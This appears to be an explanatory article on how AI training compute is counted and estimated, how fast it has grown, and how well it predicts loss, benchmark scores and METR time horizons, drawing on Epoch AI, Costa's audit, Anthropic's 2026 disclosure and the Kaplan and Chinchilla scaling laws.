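# Training Compute as a Proxy for AI Capability

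## What training compute is and why forecasters use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The largest language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. Forecasters use training compute to estimate what future AI models will be able to do. Regulators use it to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for this at 10²⁵ FLOP.

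FLOP measures a number of operations, but it is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed by which chip makers rate their products. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives its totals in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many cited compute figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems. Under the database's guide to method, *Estimation*, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and a low-precision multiplication counts the same as a high-precision one.

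### The stages of training

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine its output. Training sets their values. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Meta described the process in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The first stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After every batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Roughly half of Meta's tokens covered general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in many languages. After pre-training, the parameters encode a lot of information about language and the world, but the model does not reliably follow instructions.

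Everything after that is post-training. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds, in which the model learned first from examples of instructions and good responses, and then from human judgements about which of two responses was better. Developers have since added reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its answer is right. OpenAI released the first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. This is inference compute, which is used to run a finished model and does not count towards training compute.

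The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, and that more compute in the initial training also still helps. A quoted figure for training compute normally refers to the final training run of the released model. Earlier experiments and abandoned runs count toward a larger total, called development compute.

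### Six operations per parameter per token

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its pre-training compute with simple arithmetic. The rule comes from Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom were then at OpenAI, and has three steps.

Take a single token on its way through the model. Nearly every parameter does the same small job: it multiplies a number arriving from the previous layer, and the product goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for this forward pass. In training a backward pass follows, in which the software works out how the error would change if each parameter changed. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because at every layer the software has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the numbers that came in. That adds 4N. The sum is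 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule's main omission is part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. This part grows with the length of text that the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas put the missing share at that length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model 1,600 wide that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, the share is about 5%. The rule also needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters as N.

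Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published all three numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,200 years to finish, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

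The same calculation gives the totals below for some other models. The inputs for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla come from a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for the two Qwen models come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
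| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took slightly more compute to train, because its developers trained it on 120 times as much text. Gopher and Chinchilla took almost the same compute to train, although Gopher is four times as large.

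### Orders of magnitude and growth

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the amount by ten (one order of magnitude), because training runs vary so widely in size. The smallest language model in the table of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. On a linear axis one metre long with Grok 4 at the far end, Llama 3.1 405B would be less than eight centimetres from zero, GPT-3 would be about 0.6 millimetres from zero, and the smallest model would be too close to zero to distinguish with a light microscope. A logarithmic axis makes all of these differences visible. It also turns growth by a constant factor into a straight line, so a change in the pace of growth appears as a bend.

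Training compute has grown at a steady pace, which Epoch AI estimated at a factor of four to five a year for models released between 2010 and May 2024. Estimates for different groups of models were similar: 4.1 times a year for all notable models, 5.3 for models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, and around 5 for the largest language models since mid-2020. The estimates depend partly on which models are included. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the best estimate for top-ten models since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

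The latest figure is at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Over that period, the compute of the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold. Developers increased compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year.

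"Frontier" usually means the most capable models at a given date, but in these growth estimates Epoch AI identifies frontier models by their training compute. Anyone using compute as a proxy for capability also has to establish whether the models trained with the most compute are the most capable ones.

### Three yardsticks of ability

The simplest way to measure ability, so that it can be compared with compute, is a single benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Meta tested three sizes of Llama 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The models scored 84.5%, 95.1% and 96.8%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, they scored 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1%. The two larger models scored so close to the maximum on GSM8K that it had almost no room left to separate them. This problem, called saturation,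 is the main weakness of single benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models, because a weak model and a much weaker one both score zero on a sufficiently hard test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that each model has a single ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the expected score is

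score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, which in the original work meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, because other models took both tests. No information about compute or release dates goes into the fit, which matters for any later comparison between ability and compute.

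The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the institute set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. A limitation of the method is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

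METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) has since enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228.

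People often misread this measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works on its own, and models usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person could do in two hours, because the tasks are tidier than most real work and the human times come from people who are new to the project. The measure can also saturate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that the current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

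The two broader measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

### A proxy and the jobs people give it

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one they care about but cannot measure directly, or cannot measure in time. Car insurers use a driver's age this way because they cannot watch how the person drives.

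*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists three practical advantages of using training compute as a proxy, besides its link with capability. A developer can estimate compute before training begins. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can potentially check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls mainly on organisations with a lot of money. Benchmarks lack the first advantage because they require a trained model. In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

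How well training compute predicts capability depends on what people use it for. It has at least three uses: ranking existing models by capability, forecasting how capable the frontier will be at some future date, and screening for models that deserve scrutiny, perhaps followed by proper tests. Erben and colleagues recommend compute specifically for screening, to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over the years.

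A small invented example shows how far these jobs can come apart. Suppose that only six models exist.

| Model | Training compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 78 |
| B | 40 | 84 |
| C | 30 | 81 |
| D | 0.5 | 40 |
| E | 0.3 | 46 |
| F | 0.2 | 43 |

A regulator who wants to examine the three most capable models, and who knows only their training compute (the middle column), would pick A, B and C and get all three right. A customer using the same information to choose among those three would pick A, which is the worst of them. Among the six pairs of models with similar compute, such as A and B, the model with more compute scores higher in only two, while guessing would get three right on average. But in every pair that spans the large gap between C and D, the model with more compute scores higher.

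Suppose that a year later developers train six new models with the same amounts of compute, and better methods raise each model's score 10 points above its predecessor's. Within the new group, the regulator's method works as well as before, and the customer's works as badly. But a forecaster who used the first table to predict the new scores would be 10 points too low on every model. So evidence that compute works well for one of these purposes is weak evidence about the other two.

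Screening models by training compute is difficult because the threshold has to change as more models exceed it. The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### The argument in six premises

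Forecasting is the most demanding of the three jobs. People who forecast AI progress from compute seldom state all their reasoning, but it needs something like the following premises, which later sections test against the evidence.

1. Outsiders can know the quantity. Either developers publish their training compute or other people can estimate it closely enough to be useful.
2. More of it gives better performance. A model trained with more compute, by similar methods, does better on the tasks that people care about.
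3. The amount needed for a given ability changes slowly or predictably. Better algorithms and better data let later developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a forecaster has to know how fast the requirement falls.
4. The final training run contains most of the compute that shapes ability. If much of a model's ability came from somewhere else, such as long thinking at the time of use or imitation of a larger model, the figure for the final run would miss it.
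5. Ability, as the yardsticks measure it, tracks danger and economic value. Few people want a forecast of benchmark scores for its own sake.
6. Forecasters can foresee future compute. The growth of recent years will continue, or will slow down in a way that they can anticipate from the supply of money, chips and electricity.

The other two jobs require fewer or weaker premises. Ranking today's models requires no assumption about future compute, and it depends on premise 3 only when the models come from different years or from developers with very different methods. Screening depends heavily on the part of premise 5 about danger, but premise 2 can hold loosely, because screening only has to separate the top group from the rest.

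A forecast depends on all six premises at once, and small errors compound the further ahead it extends. Epoch AI illustrated this for premise 6 by projecting forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020). Growth of four to five times a year gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within that range, but the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. With only the data available before GPT-3, the plausible range would have been three to seven times a year. Over those 34 months, the high end gives about eleven times as much compute as the low end.

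## How training compute is counted and how much of it is known

Epoch AI estimated its figure for GPT-4 from the chips OpenAI reportedly used and how long it ran them. Outsiders have to make such estimates for most closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the parameters private. Premise 1, that outsiders can know a model's training compute, therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are. An estimate can start from the hardware or from the model.

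### Counting from the hardware

Erben and colleagues write the hardware-based estimate as a product of four numbers:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or earlier calculations finish.

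Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Suppose an outsider knew this and nothing else. Large training runs typically last two to four months, so a reasonable guess would be 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

16,384 × 10¹⁵ × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The count from parameters and tokens was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the guess is about a third too high. The error could easily have been larger. Assuming 60 days at 20% utilisation would give 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming 120 days at 60% would give 1.0 × 10²⁶, a sixfold range even though the model's chip count is public. Meta doesn't have to guess, because a developer's logs record both the hours and the utilisation.

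The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how long a training run should take from its total number of operations. Meta's chips would need 27 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or 67 days at 40% utilisation. If a developer declared that figure to a regulator but its logs showed a run of six months at 40%, either the figure or the logs would be wrong. Erben and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check.

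### Counting from the model

The parameter-based estimate, known as the 6ND rule, is very accurate for ordinary pre-training. Erben and colleagues compared it for Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed calculation that accounts for the architecture and the length of the training texts. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which differs from the 6ND estimate by about 6%. Attention over long texts adds little compute here because Meta used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of the training and texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the rest.

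The rule assumes that each token goes through the model once forwards and once backwards, and that every active parameter is updated. Some training breaks these assumptions. If a developer freezes part of a model while adding a new ability, such as handling images, the frozen parameters require four operations per token instead of six. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, ran many forward passes to evaluate a single position, so counting one pass per example leaves out most of that computation.

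Reasoning training has a similar problem, because the model must generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations. If the model learned from only one in four of the tokens it generated, each token it learned from would take 4 × 2N operations for generation and 6N for learning, or 14N in all. Applying 6ND to only the tokens it learned from would miss more than half of the compute.

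A hardware-based estimate includes all this work because it counts everything the chips did, but it cannot show what the operations were for. This matters if a law exempts some kinds of training. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions, partly because they would be hard to measure. The method also misses work done on other companies' machines, for example when a developer trains on answers from a rival's model.

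### Number formats and partly used models

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise but speeds up the arithmetic, so developers use the shortest format that keeps training stable. Most public models have been trained in a 16-bit format, though 8-bit training is spreading.

The number format doesn't affect the parameter-based estimate, but it does affect the hardware-based estimate, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used peak speeds of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 16-bit training and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit training. With these figures, an outsider who assumed the wrong format would be off by a factor of 1.5. Erben and colleagues put the usual speed difference closer to a factor of two.

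The time and energy needed for a FLOP also depend on numerical precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, so its training compute can double without any extra spending. Erben and colleagues consider the extreme case of BitNet, which has one-bit parameters. One multiplication and one addition take 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, compared with 7.66 in a 16-bit model. They divide the usual 6 by that ratio and suggest that 0.16ND might replace 6ND for such models. But this converts a count of operations into a measure of energy, which fits poorly with their own advice to count the operations actually performed.

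Mixture-of-experts models can produce much larger errors. Take an invented model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and train it on 20 trillion tokens. The correct count uses the active parameters:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all the parameters, rather than only the active ones, would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times too high. The correct figure, about 6 × 10²⁴, is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the inflated one is more than ten times the threshold. Anyone estimating the compute of a closed model therefore needs the number of active parameters, which its developer seldom publishes.

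### The final run and the work before it

Even with exact measurements, people must decide which compute to include. Erben and colleagues propose counting the compute that directly changes the parameters of the released model. This excludes experiments, discarded branches, and the generation of synthetic data (training text produced by another model). However, a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. People also disagree about whether to count the compute of a teacher model in distillation.

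Training compute is also hard to count for combined models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute of the largest component, but acknowledge that a developer could exploit this to hide operations.

Development compute includes all the work that such rules leave out. Few companies reveal how much they spend on it, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. They converted operations into money as follows:

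cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 turns seconds into hours. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before its release. For comparison, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

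| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three spent most of their R&D compute budget on work other than the final runs of released models. The share each spent on final runs covers every model in the period, so the final run of any single model accounts for even less.

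The exact percentages are less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's filing covers fees paid to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own machines, so its true share may be lower. The cost of reinforcement learning is particularly hard to estimate. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, and they don't explain the difference.

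The shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between tests. If OpenAI's other R&D work had run at half the utilisation of its final runs (a figure chosen for illustration), the final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

The compute used in the final run can still track total compute if it is a stable share of the total. Three companies are too few to establish that the share is stable, and MiniMax's estimated share is more than twice OpenAI's. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not.

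The compute used in a final training run is therefore closer to the amount needed to repeat a known recipe than to the amount needed to find it. Two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in ability if one developer used ten times as much compute on earlier experiments, which the usual figure does not include.

### What outsiders know about closed models

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models as trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten, and it gave no number for eight of the speculative ones. None of the nine high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

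Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about how much it cost to train. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million, for example, would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate for the model ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

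Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known. It then read off the compute corresponding to the closed model's score and took the median across benchmarks. It tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

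Figures inferred this way are good enough to judge whether a model is likely to be above a threshold. They can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method assumes that it does. They also tend to be too high for newer models, when better methods let a developer reach a given score with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI chose not to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, or to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute.

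### Costa's audit

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data after the forecast proved impossible without strong assumptions. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Of these, 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). The compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI, so a missing value means there was no usable estimate, not just that the developer had disclosed nothing.

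To relate compute to METR's time horizon, a researcher needs both numbers for the same system. Costa's totals break down like this:

| | Both | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All the open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and all seven were closed and released within a narrow period.

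Costa chose the systems partly for their use in the planned analysis, so the percentages do not describe AI models in general. The pattern is still informative because the missing figures are concentrated among the newest closed models, where forecasters most need data.

Developers have a commercial reason to leave these gaps. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has acknowledged that laboratories keep training compute secret to protect their competitive position, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. A similar motive shaped METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's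 research, but the same concern would apply to training compute. If a developer has learned to get more ability out of each operation, publishing its compute figure tells competitors something useful. The most efficient models are therefore plausibly among the most likely to have no published figure.

Gaps like these can bias a regression, the standard method for fitting a line through data. The software normally drops any system with a missing value and fits the line to the rest. If values were missing at random, the result would be less precise but right on average. Otherwise, it can be systematically wrong. Suppose, for example, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that every year of better methods adds another 10.

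| Model | Year | Training compute, in FLOP | Score | Compute public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 10²⁴ | 50 | Yes |
| Q | 2024 | 10²⁵ | 70 | Yes |
| R | 2025 | 10²⁶ | 90 | Yes |
| S | 2026 | 10²⁶ | 100 | No |

A line through P, Q and R fits perfectly and rises 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. That is double the true effect of compute, because methods improved at the same time and the slope includes the gains from both. A forecaster using the line would predict 90 points for S, which is too low. For a model trained in 2025 with 10²⁷ FLOP, the forecaster would predict 110, which is 10 points too high. Comparing R and S would reveal the mistake, because they used the same compute and scored differently, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute S used.

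A line through Costa's seven systems looks smooth, but the data cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or more inference compute. To separate them, a researcher would need models trained with similar compute in different years, or with very different amounts of compute in the same year. Simply adding more systems from the same period would not help much.

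### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic released some of the missing information on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss as a basis for limits on AI development, and IT之家 reported it in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. McCandlish made the same point on social media that day, adding that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan and McCandlish were listed first and second on the 2020 paper that introduced the 6ND rule.

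The statement is about most Claude models released in 2026, without naming any, so models at the top of the range could be exceptions. According to McCandlish, the majority includes some models that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay within 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, another user, objected in a reply that the claim is about most models, and is consistent with Anthropic having used more for Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5.

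Nesov's reading is closer to the statement's wording. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and small ones could make up much of the majority. The statement establishes that at least some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that the strongest ones did.

According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified in a later post that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It does not include development compute as a whole. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it.

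Nesov pointed out that the number format is also unknown. The format will matter more on newer hardware. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with about twice as fast on older chips.

The disclosure also allowed a rare check of an outsider's estimate. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 series, some versions of which came out in 2026, with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in an 8-bit format. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested that the series might have 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion and have needed half as many chips. The revised figures are still guesses, because Anthropic published only an upper limit.

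The limit does not apply to other developers. McCandlish said Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The limit also would not fill any of the 19 gaps among Costa's closed systems, because a regression needs a value for each named model. "Considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP could mean 5 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁵. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute would take about 17 months to grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

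## How closely compute tracks prediction error and benchmark scores

Premise 2, that more compute gives better performance, combines the claim that more compute lowers a model's error in predicting text with the claim that lower error raises its scores on tasks people care about. Controlled experiments over many orders of magnitude support the first claim. The evidence for the second is much messier, because it comes from smaller experiments and from comparisons between models that differ in many ways besides compute.

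### From compute to loss

Researchers measure prediction error as pretraining loss. For each token of unseen text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then average the results over all the tokens. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0 for a token, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of 7.4, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

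Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss falls with compute along a power law:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The shape of the model hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The idea that one number could stand in for performance came from this result, since it seemed that an outsider could ignore most details of a model's design.

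The law has a condition, however. It holds only if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied that division by training more than 400 models. They fitted a formula that treats size and text separately:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

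For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of roughly 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers reduce this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

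The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants matched the data poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed. The corrected formula is

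L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Equal compute, unequal loss

The corrected formula lets us compare runs that use the same compute in different ways. Each row below totals 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP under the 6ND rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
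| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |

The 280-billion-parameter model has the smallest size penalty but was trained on too little text, and the 7-billion-parameter model is too small for the amount of text it was trained on. The 70-billion-parameter model is close to the best balance. The standard error of E, about 0.03, is larger than the gap between the top two rows, but an error in E would shift all three losses by the same amount.

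Loss differences as small as 0.02 or 0.06 correspond to large differences in compute. By the same formula, a well-balanced run could match the loss of the 280-billion-parameter model with a little over half the compute, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model with about a sixth. The estimate of a sixth is rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens.

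The first two rows closely resemble Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their advice. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, worse in four and equally well in two. Besides having a different balance between size and text, Chinchilla used a newer method for updating its parameters.

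A model trained with more compute can score lower. MT-NLG 530B, which had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, used about 46% more compute than Chinchilla, a model from the same period. It scored lower than Chinchilla on four of the five tests on which Hoffmann and colleagues could compare them.

Developers no longer undertrain their models in this way, but many now deliberately overtrain them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects millions of users must also pay to run the model, and a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run.

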